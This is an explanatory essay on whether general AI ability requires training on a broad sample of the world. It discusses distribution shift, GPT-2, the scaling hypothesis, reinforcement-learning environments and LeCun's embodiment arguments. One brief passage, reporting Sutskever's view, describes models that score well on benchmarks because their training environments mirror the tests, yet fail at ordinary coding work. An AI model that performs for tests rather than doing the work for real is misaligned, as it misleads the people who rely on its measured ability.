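# Whether general learning requires training on a broad sample of the world

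## What it means to train on a task, a corpus or the world

A machine-learning system gets its abilities from examples, and critics have long argued that those abilities extend no further than the examples. A program trained only on the board game Go plays only Go. Critics say that a language model trained on internet text learns about the text but not the world it describes. On this view, both systems lack general intelligence because of their training data, and the solution would be to train on a broad sample of the world. Experiments can settle part of this dispute, but another part depends on what people mean by "general" and "a broad sample".

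### Learning from examples

Most of the systems discussed here are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. To train a network to play Go, a training program gives it a board position, and the network outputs a probability for each possible move. The training program compares this output with a target, such as the move a strong player made, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for millions of positions. A language model is trained in the same way, except that it is given a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a score instead of being shown the right move, and the training program makes the actions that led to high scores more likely.

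The training distribution is the range of examples a system learns from and how often each kind occurs. Generalisation means doing well on cases that were not in the training data. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, measures it by the gap between a system's performance on the examples it has seen and on new ones. A small gap is only a good result if the system performed well on the seen examples. His example is a translator trained on United Nations documents. New UN documents are produced by the same process as the old ones, so a test on them is in distribution. Requests from ordinary users have more colloquial phrasing and different sentence lengths, and any such statistical difference puts the test out of distribution.

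Suppose a Go network learned from games on the standard 19-by-19 board. A new position from a similar game is in distribution. A position on a 25-by-25 board is out of distribution because, although the rules are the same, the centre is bigger and the corners matter less. A chess position is much further out, since the network has no input to represent a bishop and no output to move one. "Out of distribution" covers both cases, so the claim that a system fails out of distribution means little until someone specifies how the test differs from the training.

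No system can succeed on every such test. Arjovsky calls out-of-distribution generalisation unsolvable without assumptions about the task, because a system can't carry anything over from training data unrelated to the test. It is reasonable to assume that local fights between stones work the same way on the bigger Go board. Little carries over from Go to chess beyond taking turns and looking ahead.

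*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that much of learning theory treats the training distribution as fixed and concentrates on the choice of model. That made sense when a system was built for one task. Once people expect a system to handle tasks that nobody specified at training time, the choice of training data becomes central, and the paper finds little in existing theory to guide it.

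### What "general" can mean

"General learning" can mean that one system has many skills, such as translating, writing code and playing Go. It can also mean doing well on unfamiliar cases, as when a Go player plays a decent game the first time they try a 25-by-25 board. Or it can mean acquiring new skills quickly, the way the same player might pick up chess over a few weekends. Researchers call this last ability sample efficiency (how little data a learner needs to reach a given skill level), and some define intelligence this way.

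A system can have one of these without the others. For example, a program could have ten thousand skills, each learned from separate data, and still fail at a skill it wasn't trained on.

Arjovsky wrote in his 2019 thesis that AI systems are narrow, and that those trained on one or a few tasks can do only those tasks. This no longer describes the range of skills a system can have, since a single current model can do mathematics, repair software and search the web, but it has held up better as a description of how quickly systems learn. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, takes it as given that today's systems need much more data than a person to learn a new skill, and that what they learn transfers less well to new situations. The essay treats the two weaknesses as probably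 connected, because both leave a system weak wherever data are scarce.

The strength of the argument for broad training data depends on what "general" means. If it means having many skills, the obvious remedy is to add data for the missing ones, however expensive that is. If it means coping with unfamiliar cases, broader data will leave fewer cases unfamiliar but may not help with those that remain. If it means learning quickly, the problem could be the way the system learns, which no choice of examples would fix.

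### The trained model and the learning algorithm

People who say that a Go program "can only play Go" may mean the trained model, which is the network with its trained weights, or the learning algorithm, which is the procedure that set those weights. Forethought distinguishes the two by noting that a network trained on chess does badly at Go, while the algorithm that mastered chess also mastered Go.

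DeepMind described the AlphaZero algorithm in 2018. It starts from random weights, learns by playing against itself, and produces a separate network for each game. Finzi and colleagues stress that it uses no human data, only the rules of the game and the algorithm itself. Forethought also cites the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, which researchers developed for text and then found to work for images, sounds and controlling agents.

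So the narrowness of a trained Go network is no evidence that its learning algorithm is narrow. AlphaZero's success at several games also does not show that any one of its networks is general. The algorithm has limits too. It needs exact rules that a computer can run millions of times and a clear result at the end of each game, and few situations outside games supply either. Forethought's claim that learning algorithms transfer well is accordingly limited to algorithms that do not look highly specialised to the domain they came from.

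In language models, the two objects overlap because the trained model can itself do some learning. It can pick up a new task from examples in the input without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. Forethought considers this much more sample-efficient and flexible than training from scratch, though still with large weaknesses. If training on broad data gives a model this ability, then data can improve how a system learns as well as what it knows.

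### Quantity, quality, coverage and proportion

"Better data" is as ambiguous as "general learning". Forethought uses a division that it credits to Herbie Bradley:

- Quantity is more data of a kind already present, such as more Wikipedia articles or, for the Go network, more games by similar players on the same board.
- Quality is data that teach the same skills at a higher level, such as worked solutions by experts or games by stronger players.
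- Coverage is data on knowledge and skills that the existing set lacks. Games on larger boards would add coverage, and so would chess.

Forethought gives financial models in spreadsheets as one example of missing coverage. A dataset may contain many finished spreadsheets but no record of how an expert builds one. Much of what people put on the internet likewise shows the product without the work that led to it.

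People who complain that a Go program knows only Go are objecting to the coverage of its training data, so training it on a billion more Go games, or on perfect ones, would not address their complaint.

Coverage also differs from representativeness, though "a broad sample of the world" could mean either. Let $W(x)$ be how often a kind of situation $x$ occurs in the world, and $P(x)$ how often it occurs in the training data. The data cover the world if every kind of situation that occurs in the world appears in them at least once, so that $P(x)>0$ wherever $W(x)>0$. They are representative if each kind appears as often as it does in the world, so that $P(x)=W(x)$ for every $x$.

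Covering the world's situations and matching their proportions can conflict in practice. If a situation makes up one in ten million of those the world presents, the chance that a random sample of a million examples contains no case of it is $(1-10^{-7})^{10^6}$, or about 90%. To be sure of including it, the collector has to search for it. Doing this for thousands of rare situations improves coverage, but the sample's proportions no longer match the world's. Anyone who asks for training on "the world" therefore has to say whether they want coverage or matching proportions.

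### What frontier models train on in 2026

"Trained on internet text" was a fair short description of early large language models, but it leaves out too much of the data developers use now.

European Union law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. For OpenAI's current flagship model, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Besides web pages and source code, the data include material generated by earlier OpenAI models and examples of knowledge work that experienced professionals made for training. The stated aim is "broad topical, geographic, linguistic, and format coverage", with no mention of matching the world's proportions. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, gives the same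 size ranges for text and images. It also lists prompts and preference data used in reinforcement learning and text from physical documents the company acquired, but no audio or video.

These forms give size ranges and general descriptions but not proportions, which have to come from developers who publish their methods. The most open of these is the K2 team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, whose *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents a family of six models. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, teaches a model to predict the next token and gives it most of its knowledge. Four of the six models were trained on 22 trillion tokens at this stage, and the team generated about 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pretraining. Web text, including material that software had rewritten or turned into questions and answers, makes up roughly a third of the mix. Most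 of the rest is code, mathematics, synthetic examples of reasoning and planning, and text in other languages. Much of this also derives from the internet, since the code comes from public repositories and the models that write synthetic text learned from the web.

The team chose this mix by test scores, without asking whether it resembled the world. It compared three candidates by forecasting how a large model trained on each would score on 13 benchmarks. In trial runs with small models, the candidate with the most question-and-answer and instruction examples scored 40.5 points, and the one with the most web text scored 36.6. The forecast for a model about twenty times larger reversed the order, with 55.1 for the first and 57.4 for the second, so the team chose the one with the most web text.

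After pretraining, developers train the model on more carefully chosen data and then with reinforcement learning. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the team trained separate experts in five areas, including web search, tool use and scientific reasoning. Each expert acted in an environment (a sandboxed computer, a search engine or a simulated user), and a program scored the result. The team then merged the experts into one model.

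*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes such environments in more detail. The company built tasks in coding, office work, visual design and computer security. For the office tasks alone it made thousands of environments, each with a workspace of files and a set of software tools. Many of the tools were local imitations that reproduced a real program's operations and error messages. Each update to the weights used 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks. During this training the larger model's score on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, rose from 58.4 to 72.6, and scores rose in the other three areas too. Since the model had practised all four areas, the gains are evidence that one system can learn many skills, but much weaker evidence that it can handle unfamiliar cases.

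When the K2-Horizon team tested its merged model, it found weaknesses with unfamiliar formats of harness, the program that connects a model to its tools. The team then trained the model further on demonstrations aimed at such gaps, which brought the unfamiliar cases into the training distribution. Forethought similarly says that generalisation from reinforcement learning still seems fairly limited, and that if it stays that way, automating AI research may require data made for most parts of the work. That data could come from recordings of researchers' screens or from large numbers of purpose-built environments.

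None of this refutes the charge that the models do not know the world. OpenAI used part of its audio and video only as transcripts, captions or other descriptions, and the environments of K2-Horizon and MiMo-V2.6 are software. OpenAI and Anthropic both marked "not applicable" on the EU form's line for other kinds of data, where a robot's touch-sensor readings or motor-command logs would presumably go.

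### The argument in premises

With these distinctions in hand, the argument can go into five premises.

1. Present systems learn from a narrow part of the world: a single game, a task dataset (data gathered for one task, such as labelled photographs), or a corpus of recorded text, images and sound.
2. A trained system does well on cases like its training examples and badly on cases unlike them.
3. A system with general intelligence has to do well across the whole range of situations that the world presents.
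4. People could assemble a training set that represents that range.
5. Present learning methods, given such a set, would learn from it what the range demands.

Premises 1 to 3 lead to the conclusion that present systems lack general intelligence. With premises 4 and 5, they also lead to the conclusion that training on a representative sample of the world would make systems generally intelligent.

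The first three premises are not enough to show that systems fall short *because of* their data. Premise 2 describes what happens when a particular kind of learner trains on a particular set of examples, and the failure may be due as much to the learner as to the examples. A person who has played only Go can still learn chess without first playing a representative sample of board games. Attributing the failure to the data also requires premise 5, that the same method would succeed with different data.

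The main positions in the debate differ over premises 4 and 5. Those who think wide data are enough accept premise 5 but weaken premise 4, since they hold that the data must be varied but need not match the world's proportions. Others hold that the data must come from perceiving and acting, so no collection of recordings, however large, could meet the requirement in premise 4. Those who blame the learning method reject premise 5.

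## The view that a wide enough body of data produces general ability

OpenAI published an early and influential statement of the view that wide data are enough for general ability when it announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019.

### GPT-2 and the case against single-task training

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) wrote that the systems of their day did well on the tasks they were trained for but could fail when the data or the task changed slightly. They suspected that "the prevalence of single task training on single domain datasets" was a major reason.

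The obvious remedy was to train one network on many tasks, but building the tasks by hand would not supply enough of them. For a system meant to handle new tasks, each task, with its dataset and objective, counts as a single training example. Systems of the time needed hundreds or thousands of examples to generalise well, but the two most ambitious multitask projects had combined only 10 and 17 tasks.

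Radford and colleagues looked for tasks in text that people had already written. A system with one task estimates $p(\text{output} \mid \text{input})$. A general system has to estimate $p(\text{output} \mid \text{input}, \text{task})$, since the same article might need a summary or a translation. Ordinary language can express the task, the input and the output. For example, a news story in English that quotes a politician in French and then explains what the words mean demonstrates translation, and a model can't predict the explanation well without translating the quotation. A network that only predicts text would therefore practise many tasks that nobody had labelled, provided the text was varied enough.

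To test this, the team collected about 8 million web pages (40 gigabytes of text) that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and upvoted. It trained four models of different sizes on these pages and tested them with no further training. The largest model, GPT-2, scored 55 on a reading-comprehension test, compared with 89 for people. That matched or beat three of four baseline systems, all of which had trained on the test's own set of more than 127,000 questions. GPT-2 could also translate French into English, but badly. The team had tried to filter out pages in other languages, and only about 10 megabytes of French remained in the training data. GPT-2's summaries of news articles scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the article, and it answered 4.1% of factual questions correctly.

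So training on varied text taught one model to do several tasks, most of them poorly. The results are weaker evidence about the diagnosis, because the four models differed in size and all trained on the same pages. The closest test of breadth compares GPT-2 with earlier language models that specialised in one kind of text. GPT-2 beat the best published results on seven of eight datasets without training on any of them. However, some of its largest gains came on datasets of only one or two million tokens, which gave the specialists little to learn from. On the largest dataset, GPT-2 did much worse than the specialist. Radford and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's size and to its shuffled sentences, which remove any long-range structure. GPT-2 also had more text, and more varied text, than most of its rivals, so the comparison can't separate the effects of quantity and variety.

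OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the announcement of GPT-2, predicted that more data and computing power would raise the scores further. In May 2020 the company announced GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, 117 times as many as GPT-2. Training sets have since grown as well. At roughly four bytes per token, GPT-2's held about 10 billion tokens, and four of the K2-Horizon models trained on about two thousand times as many. The 2019 diagnosis no longer applies to the leading language models in one respect, since whatever still limits them isn't training on a single task in a single domain.

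### Why predicting text might teach reasoning

GPT-3 surprised many people with its skill at in-context learning, which GPT-2 had hardly shown. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by Gwern Branwen, offers an explanation. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that researchers need only a network design that works when made larger. If they train ever bigger versions on enough varied data, sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on all of the data at once.

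The argument depends on how training measures error. If a model gives probability $p$ to the character that actually comes next, its loss on that character is $-\log_2 p$ bits, and training lowers the average over all characters. A model that knows nothing and guesses among 256 possible values has a loss of $\log_2 256 = 8$ bits. Branwen gives rough figures for what happens next:

| What the model has learned | Loss per character |
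|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 bits |
| How often each letter and the space occur | about 5 bits |
| Which words exist, and how punctuation works | 3 to 4 bits |
| Which words tend to appear near each other | just under 3 bits |
| Enough word order for sentences to start making sense | about 2 bits |
| Enough consistency to sound human for a few sentences | 1 to 2 bits |
| What human readers achieve at the same task | about 0.7 bits |

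The early gains are large because letter frequencies help with every character in the corpus, but later gains are tiny. In a 73-character sentence about a woman called Janelle, a model that guesses at random between "he" and "she" has a loss of one bit at that word, or about 0.014 bits per character over the sentence. Any human reader would notice the wrong pronoun at once, yet it barely changes the average loss. Having a dead character speak again ten sentences later would add even less loss per character.

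Once a model has learned the surface patterns, it can reduce its loss further only where the next word depends on grammar, a fact, or what has happened in a story. If ice cream goes into a freezer, for example, a model that predicts "melt" will have a slightly higher loss each time until it represents something about freezers.

A model might instead memorise the answers, and small networks trained on small datasets often do. Branwen uses addition to explain why this stops working as the data grows. A network could probably store tens of thousands of individual sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would take up. But there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers alone, and an internet-sized corpus contains sums of every length in every kind of context. The lookup table grows with the number of examples while the procedure stays the same size, so at some point the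 procedure becomes the more compact way to predict the text.

The last step applies the same reasoning to whole tasks. A varied corpus contains a huge number of small tasks, such as a glossary with its own layout, a quiz, or a table of conversions between obscure units. Many of them turn up only a few times and in slightly different forms, so they are hard to learn separately. In-context learning, a general procedure for inferring the pattern in the preceding text and continuing it, lowers the loss on all of them. If this is right, variety matters more than volume, since a model trained on a billion copies of the same quiz would only need to learn that quiz.

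Branwen found the argument logically sound but, before GPT-3, unconvincing. It shows that a perfect predictor of human text would need to understand a great deal, but not that training would produce anything close to one. The corpus might need to be larger than all existing text. The network might fill its capacity with ever more trivia, or its design might cause it to stop improving well before it learned abstractions. This worry is more serious because training reduces the average error, and the errors that call for reasoning contribute the least to that average.

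GPT-3 is evidence against the most pessimistic of these possibilities, since its loss continued the downward curve seen in smaller models. But in the formula that Branwen takes from the GPT-3 results, loss is proportional to $C^{-0.048}$, where $C$ is the computing power used in training, so a thousandfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by only about 28%. The formula also doesn't predict which abilities a given drop will bring. Branwen knew of nobody who had predicted that in-context learning would appear at GPT-3's size, or who could say what the next drop would add.

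### AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3

Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) argue in *Sweatshop data is over* that training data was the main difference between GPT-3 and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind system that learned Go by playing against itself. They say AlphaGo Zero used more training compute than GPT-3 but could only play Go, while GPT-3 could write essays, code and translate. They write for Mechanize, a company that builds reinforcement learning environments and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

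Mechanize's claim that AlphaGo Zero used more compute than GPT-3 is doubtful. *The Scaling Hypothesis* cites OpenAI's figures of 3,640 petaflop/s-days for GPT-3 and 1,860 for AlphaGo Zero. A petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations a second for a day, so the totals are about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ and $1.6 \times 10^{23}$ operations, and GPT-3 used roughly twice as much. *Parameter Scaling Comes for RL, Maybe*, a 2023 blog post on larger models in reinforcement learning, agrees with Mechanize but gives no number. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), an account of the research group Epoch AI's dataset of large models, places both systems above $10^{23}$ operations, which fits either ordering.

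Rahman and colleagues put GPT-2's training compute below $10^{23}$ operations, which is less than AlphaGo Zero used, yet GPT-2 could attempt to translate text, summarize it and answer questions about it. Using more compute on Go games evidently doesn't produce ability at anything else. The argument for broad data doesn't really depend on AlphaGo Zero having used more compute, however.

It is harder to credit the whole difference to data, because almost everything else about the two systems differed as well:

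- **Objective.** AlphaGo Zero's training made winning moves more likely, and GPT-3's training improved its prediction of the next token.
- **Network.** AlphaGo Zero's network took in a Go position and put out moves, so it had no means of reading or writing a sentence. GPT-3's Transformer could process any string of text.
- **Search.** AlphaGo Zero looked ahead through a tree of possible moves before choosing one. GPT-3 produced its next token directly.
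- **Size.** The largest game-playing networks that *Parameter Scaling Comes for RL, Maybe* lists from before 2023 had under 160 million weights, less than a thousandth of GPT-3's. Reinforcement learning projects spent their compute on playing more games.

A cleaner comparison would keep the network fixed. Suppose OpenAI had trained GPT-3's Transformer only on written records of Go games. It would presumably have learned to continue Go records and been useless for essays. This thought experiment supports the claim that narrow data will keep even a flexible network narrow, but not the stronger claim that wide data will make a flexible network general. Mechanize also compared how many things each system could do without considering how well it did them. AlphaGo Zero played Go at a superhuman level, while GPT-3 was far from the best available system at many of its tasks.

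Nobody chose AlphaGo Zero's training games directly either, since the rules of Go fixed what they could contain. In reinforcement learning, a developer chooses the training distribution by choosing the environment.

### Why pretraining seemed to need no choice of data

Ilya Sutskever, one of the researchers behind GPT-2, described this difference in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said that when developers only did pretraining, they needed all the text they could get, so they didn't have to decide which data to use or which skills to teach. People had written that text for their own purposes and had put much of what they do and think into it. Sutskever called it "the whole world as projected by people onto text".

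The phrase is the most attractive version of the case for wide data, since it explains how a corpus could cover much of the world without anyone planning the coverage. But it also implies a limit, because a projection loses information, and this one keeps only what people thought worth writing down.

The word "everything" also needs some qualification, because developers select their training data. For GPT-2, OpenAI rejected a much larger web crawl because many of its pages were unintelligible, and used Reddit votes to choose better pages. The K2-Horizon team compared three mixes before settling on one. Pretraining did free developers from having to list in advance the tasks a model should learn, as Radford and colleagues had wanted.

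Reinforcement learning again requires a list of things to train on. Somebody has to build each environment and decide what counts as success in it, and Sutskever noted that the range of possible environments is enormous. He had heard that every company has teams producing new ones. He suspected that these teams, without quite meaning to, take their ideas from the published tests they want the next model to do well on. If models also generalise poorly beyond their training, as he believes, this could explain why they score so well on tests and then fail at ordinary work. One of his examples was a coding model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second.

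Patel saw two ways to respond. Developers could widen the set of environments until it covered good judgement about software as well as programming contests. Or they could look for a method that lets a model learn from one environment and improve at others. The first response still relies on broad data to produce general ability.

### Repeating GPT-3's breadth in reinforcement learning

In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, also written for Mechanize, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) turn the first response into a plan. Before GPT-3, developers usually pretrained a language model and then trained it further on each task they cared about. GPT-3 often matched or beat these models with only a few examples in its input. Barnett and colleagues think reinforcement learning in 2025 was still at the earlier stage, with training in a few narrow environments producing skills that failed outside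 them. They predict that training across thousands of varied environments will produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks.

Barnett and colleagues also estimate how long people would need to do the tasks used in this training. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, a person would need 3 million minutes, or nearly six years of nonstop work. The model's reinforcement learning used about $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations. Matching the pretraining compute of a frontier model, around $6 \times 10^{26}$ operations, would take a thousand times as much, or roughly 6,000 years of tasks. Allowing for uncertainty about how often a model repeats each task, they settle on about 10,000 years, which they compare to the total human effort behind the video game *GTA V*.

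Nobody could write that many tasks by hand, so they propose to take them from existing software, which is as plentiful online as text. In what they call replication training, a model receives a detailed specification of a program and has to write code that behaves exactly like the original. The code is then checked against the original. The easier programs would be small command-line tools, and the harder ones websites, professional software and games. The tasks would require a model to read carefully and recover from mistakes over work that might take a person months.

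Barnett and colleagues admit that good automatic tests take a lot of work to write and that programmers rarely need to copy a program exactly. They doubt that replication training would bring models all the way to human abilities, and they think models trained this way might still be poor at management or at planning outside software.

The analogy with GPT-3 has a further gap. The figure of 10,000 years comes from matching a compute budget, so it estimates the quantity of training but not how different the tasks have to be. On the scaling hypothesis, those differences make one general procedure more efficient than many special ones. Ten thousand years of copying software would cover software very thoroughly but little else. GPT-3's corpus included cooking, law and gossip because people write about those things anyway, but no comparable stock of ready-made environments exists for most of what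 people do. The prediction has some precedent on a small scale, since a DeepMind agent trained on a vast pool of generated games learned to adapt to unfamiliar ones within a few attempts.

Developers have invested heavily in the idea. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts of the AI industry, say that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that major gains now come from more compute for reinforcement learning. Xiaomi's thousands of office environments for MiMo-V2.6 are on the scale Barnett and colleagues had in mind, but all involve a single kind of work.

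Training in these environments has raised scores on the kinds of work they cover. There is less evidence that models adapt to entirely new tasks, which was the point of the comparison with GPT-3, and Forethought still judged in 2026 that generalisation from reinforcement learning was fairly limited. The number of environments may also matter less than the plan assumed. *Echoverse* (Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research report on agents that operate computers, observes that developers can now generate environments in bulk, so the main constraint is what each one contains. It attributes the gains partly to how much behaviour an environment can reproduce and whether it targets an interaction that the agent fails at. Building environments around known failures is very different from training on everything, because someone must first find out what the agent can't do.

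## The view that the data must come from perceiving and acting in the world

A model trained in thousands of software environments would still learn mostly about software, and web text contains only what people chose to write. Some researchers think developers are using the wrong source of data. The mildest version of their view is that text leaves out most of what the senses supply, so training should include video and other sensor data. A stronger version is that no recordings are enough, because a learner has to act and see what happens. The most radical version is that the world is too large and changes too much for any fixed training set, so a system has to keep learning as long as it is in use.

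### What text leaves out

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues for sensory data by counting bytes. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, compared the text behind a language model with what a child has seen by the age of four. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun counted 2 million optic nerve fibres and assumed that each carries 10 bytes a second, which gives

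$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times (2 \times 10^6) \times 10 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{15} \text{ bytes.}$$

The model had trained on $10^{13}$ tokens of two bytes each, or $2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes. The child had taken in 58 times as much data, which LeCun rounded to 50.

LeCun has since changed the inputs. His slides (LeCun, 2025) have the new figures, and he repeated them in *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University (LeCun, 2026).

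| | March 2024 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes per second in each nerve fibre | 10 | 1 |
| Bytes the child has seen | $1.15 \times 10^{15}$ | $1.15 \times 10^{14}$ |
| Tokens in the model's corpus | $10^{13}$ | $3 \times 10^{13}$ |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Bytes in the corpus | $2 \times 10^{13}$ | $9 \times 10^{13}$ |
| Child's total divided by model's | 58 | 1.3 |
| Waking hours the child needs to match the model | about 280 | 12,500 |

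In the 2026 slides, the child has still seen more data than the model, but only slightly more. The gap shrank mostly because the slides use a lower estimate of how much data the eyes send to the brain, and the result depends heavily on that estimate. If the two optic nerves together carried 10 megabits a second, which is towards the top of some other estimates, the child would have seen $7.2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes, slightly less than the model. In summer 2026 LeCun told a conference in Paris only that the two amounts are about equal, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* and French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*.

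Bytes are a poor measure of what either learner gets. The sentence "The cup fell off the table and broke" is 36 bytes. At LeCun's revised rate, a person watching it happen for one second takes in 2 million bytes, most of them about parts of the room that haven't changed. The podcaster Lex Fridman raised this objection in the 2024 interview published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He suggested that language is already compressed and might hold enough information to build an understanding of the physical world. LeCun answered that language describes the world only approximately, and that people do much of their thinking without words, such as when they imagine a bottle turned on its side.

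That answer is about what the data contain, and it is better than the byte count. Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, give examples of what descriptions lose. A caption that reads "a room with toys on the floor" suggests a mess, but messiness is a matter of degree and opinion. A writer could add exact details, such as the angle at which a smiling person's mouth turns up, but the description would soon become unwieldy and still be incomplete. Any explanation of why a banana is ripe enough to eat ultimately depends on people having eaten bananas of that shade. In the terms used earlier, text has gaps in its coverage, and more text of the same kind won't fill them.

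### People blind or deaf from birth

LeCun's figure for the child counts only the optic nerve, so by his method a child blind from birth has received no data. Yet people who are blind or deaf from birth have ordinary general intelligence. Dwarkesh Patel makes this argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He estimates that the senses supply a person with tens to hundreds of billions of tokens' worth of data by adulthood, and infers from blind and deaf people that this data isn't what makes humans intelligent. Patel cites no studies for the comparison. Deaf children who get no sign language early in life can suffer lasting harm, but the harm comes from a lack of language, and deaf children who grow up with signing parents do not have this problem.

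This is strong evidence against the idea that general intelligence needs a huge volume of sensory data. It also suggests that a gap in coverage removes particular skills but leaves general ability intact. A person who has never seen can't pick out a red shirt by sight, but can reason about shirts, shops and money as well as sighted people can.

It doesn't follow that text alone would be enough. A blind child reaches for things, drops them, bumps into furniture and asks about it. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, grasped what words were for when her teacher spelled "water" into one of her hands while water from a pump ran over the other. All of these people had bodies and learned partly from what happened when they acted. The evidence also concerns human brains, which evolution may have prepared to learn from little data, so an artificial network might need more.

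### LeCun's current position

The obstacle isn't simply a shortage of visual data, because developers could have fixed that by now. In his slides, LeCun himself equates the child's 16,000 waking hours with half an hour of YouTube uploads. His 2026 slides list a million hours of video in the training data of V-JEPA 2, a model that learns from video, which is over 60 times what the child has seen.

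LeCun thinks the fault lies both in the data and in the way most models learn from video. A language model can give a probability to every possible next word because the vocabulary is finite, he argues, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video (LeCun and Manyika 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). When a camera pans across a room, the model can't know the pattern of the carpet about to come into view, and training it to predict such details teaches it little. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), first turns a scene into a more abstract representation. It then predicts the next representation, which can leave out whatever is unpredictable. V-JEPA 2 works this way. LeCun would therefore not expect a language model to acquire common sense just because someone added video to its corpus.

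LeCun doesn't describe his goal as general intelligence either. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv, 2026) argues that human intelligence isn't general in any meaningful way. Evolution fitted people to the tasks that mattered for survival, and they can't see how much lies outside that range. Magnus Carlsen, for example, seems brilliant at chess because other people are bad at it, but an ordinary computer can beat him. The paper proposes a different goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence, which is a system that can learn to exceed people at anything they do and can also learn useful tasks they can't do. It measures progress by how quickly the system learns something new.

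Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had objected to this view of human intelligence in December 2025. They said it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no brain has enough of any of these, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Much of this disagreement is about what "general" means. The paper also relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best on every possible problem. But those problems include ones with no pattern to learn, so the theorem does not rule out one system that learns everything people can.

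If a system is judged by how quickly it learns after training, then a good training set is one that prepares it to learn quickly, and resembling the world is not a merit in itself. Goldfeder and colleagues favour training on large amounts of unlabelled data for generic knowledge, followed by specialisation. They argue that tasks as different as folding proteins and folding laundry should be done by different AIs.

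### Acting and seeing the consequences

LeCun wants AI systems to have a world model, an internal representation that predicts how a situation will change. His version takes the present state $s_t$ and a possible action $a_t$ and predicts the next state $s_{t+1}$, so that a system can compare plans before it carries one out. According to Brown University (2026), he said in a lecture there that choosing an action without being able to predict its consequences is a very bad method and might be dangerous.

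To learn what actions do, a system needs data in which actions occur, and watching can mislead it. Suppose a learner sees snapshots of thousands of rooms, some with a heater running. People mostly turn on heaters in cold rooms, so the rooms with running heaters may be colder on average, and the learner could conclude that heaters cool a room. It could correct the mistake by switching on a heater and waiting. Statisticians distinguish $P(\text{cold} \mid \text{heater on})$, which the snapshots show, from $P(\text{cold} \mid do(\text{heater on}))$, which describes the result of switching the heater on. More snapshots improve the estimate of the first quantity but don't bring it any closer to the second.

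Acting also lets a learner choose its own examples. Suppose a learner is trying to find how far a cup can stick out over the edge of a table before it falls, to within a thousandth of the cup's width. If it can place the cup itself, it can halve the remaining range with each try and finish in 10 tries. A learner that watches other people leave cups in random positions would need about 2,000 of them to get equally close. LeCun sees infants of about eight months choosing examples this way when they throw toy after toy from a highchair and watch them fall. In his view, a system that could identify which of its predictions were unreliable could seek out experience as infants do.

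In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose a research programme centred on action. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. By "experience" they mean data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment. They expect there to be far more of this data than of the human data that today's systems use, and they argue that AI needs it to get beyond what people already know. An agent trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago might explain it by Newton's mechanics. People moved from one way of thinking to the next by testing ideas against the world, so an agent that only imitates people can't get beyond their current way of thinking.

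Silver and Sutton's best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from the environment in the same way. For example, if an expert marks cake recipes before anyone bakes them, an agent trained on those marks can't discover a cake that the expert would underrate. The agent learns from the result if someone bakes the cake and reports how it tasted.

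Sutton made the case again in a 2025 talk, which his research institute, Amii, published as *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025). Silver and Sutton credit human data with giving language models "a sweeping level of generality", and they accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level. They also say that earlier reinforcement learning systems, trained in simulations with exact rewards, never progressed to open-ended problems in the real world. But they argue that the move to human data gave up the ability to discover new knowledge, and they want to combine that ability with the generality of language models.

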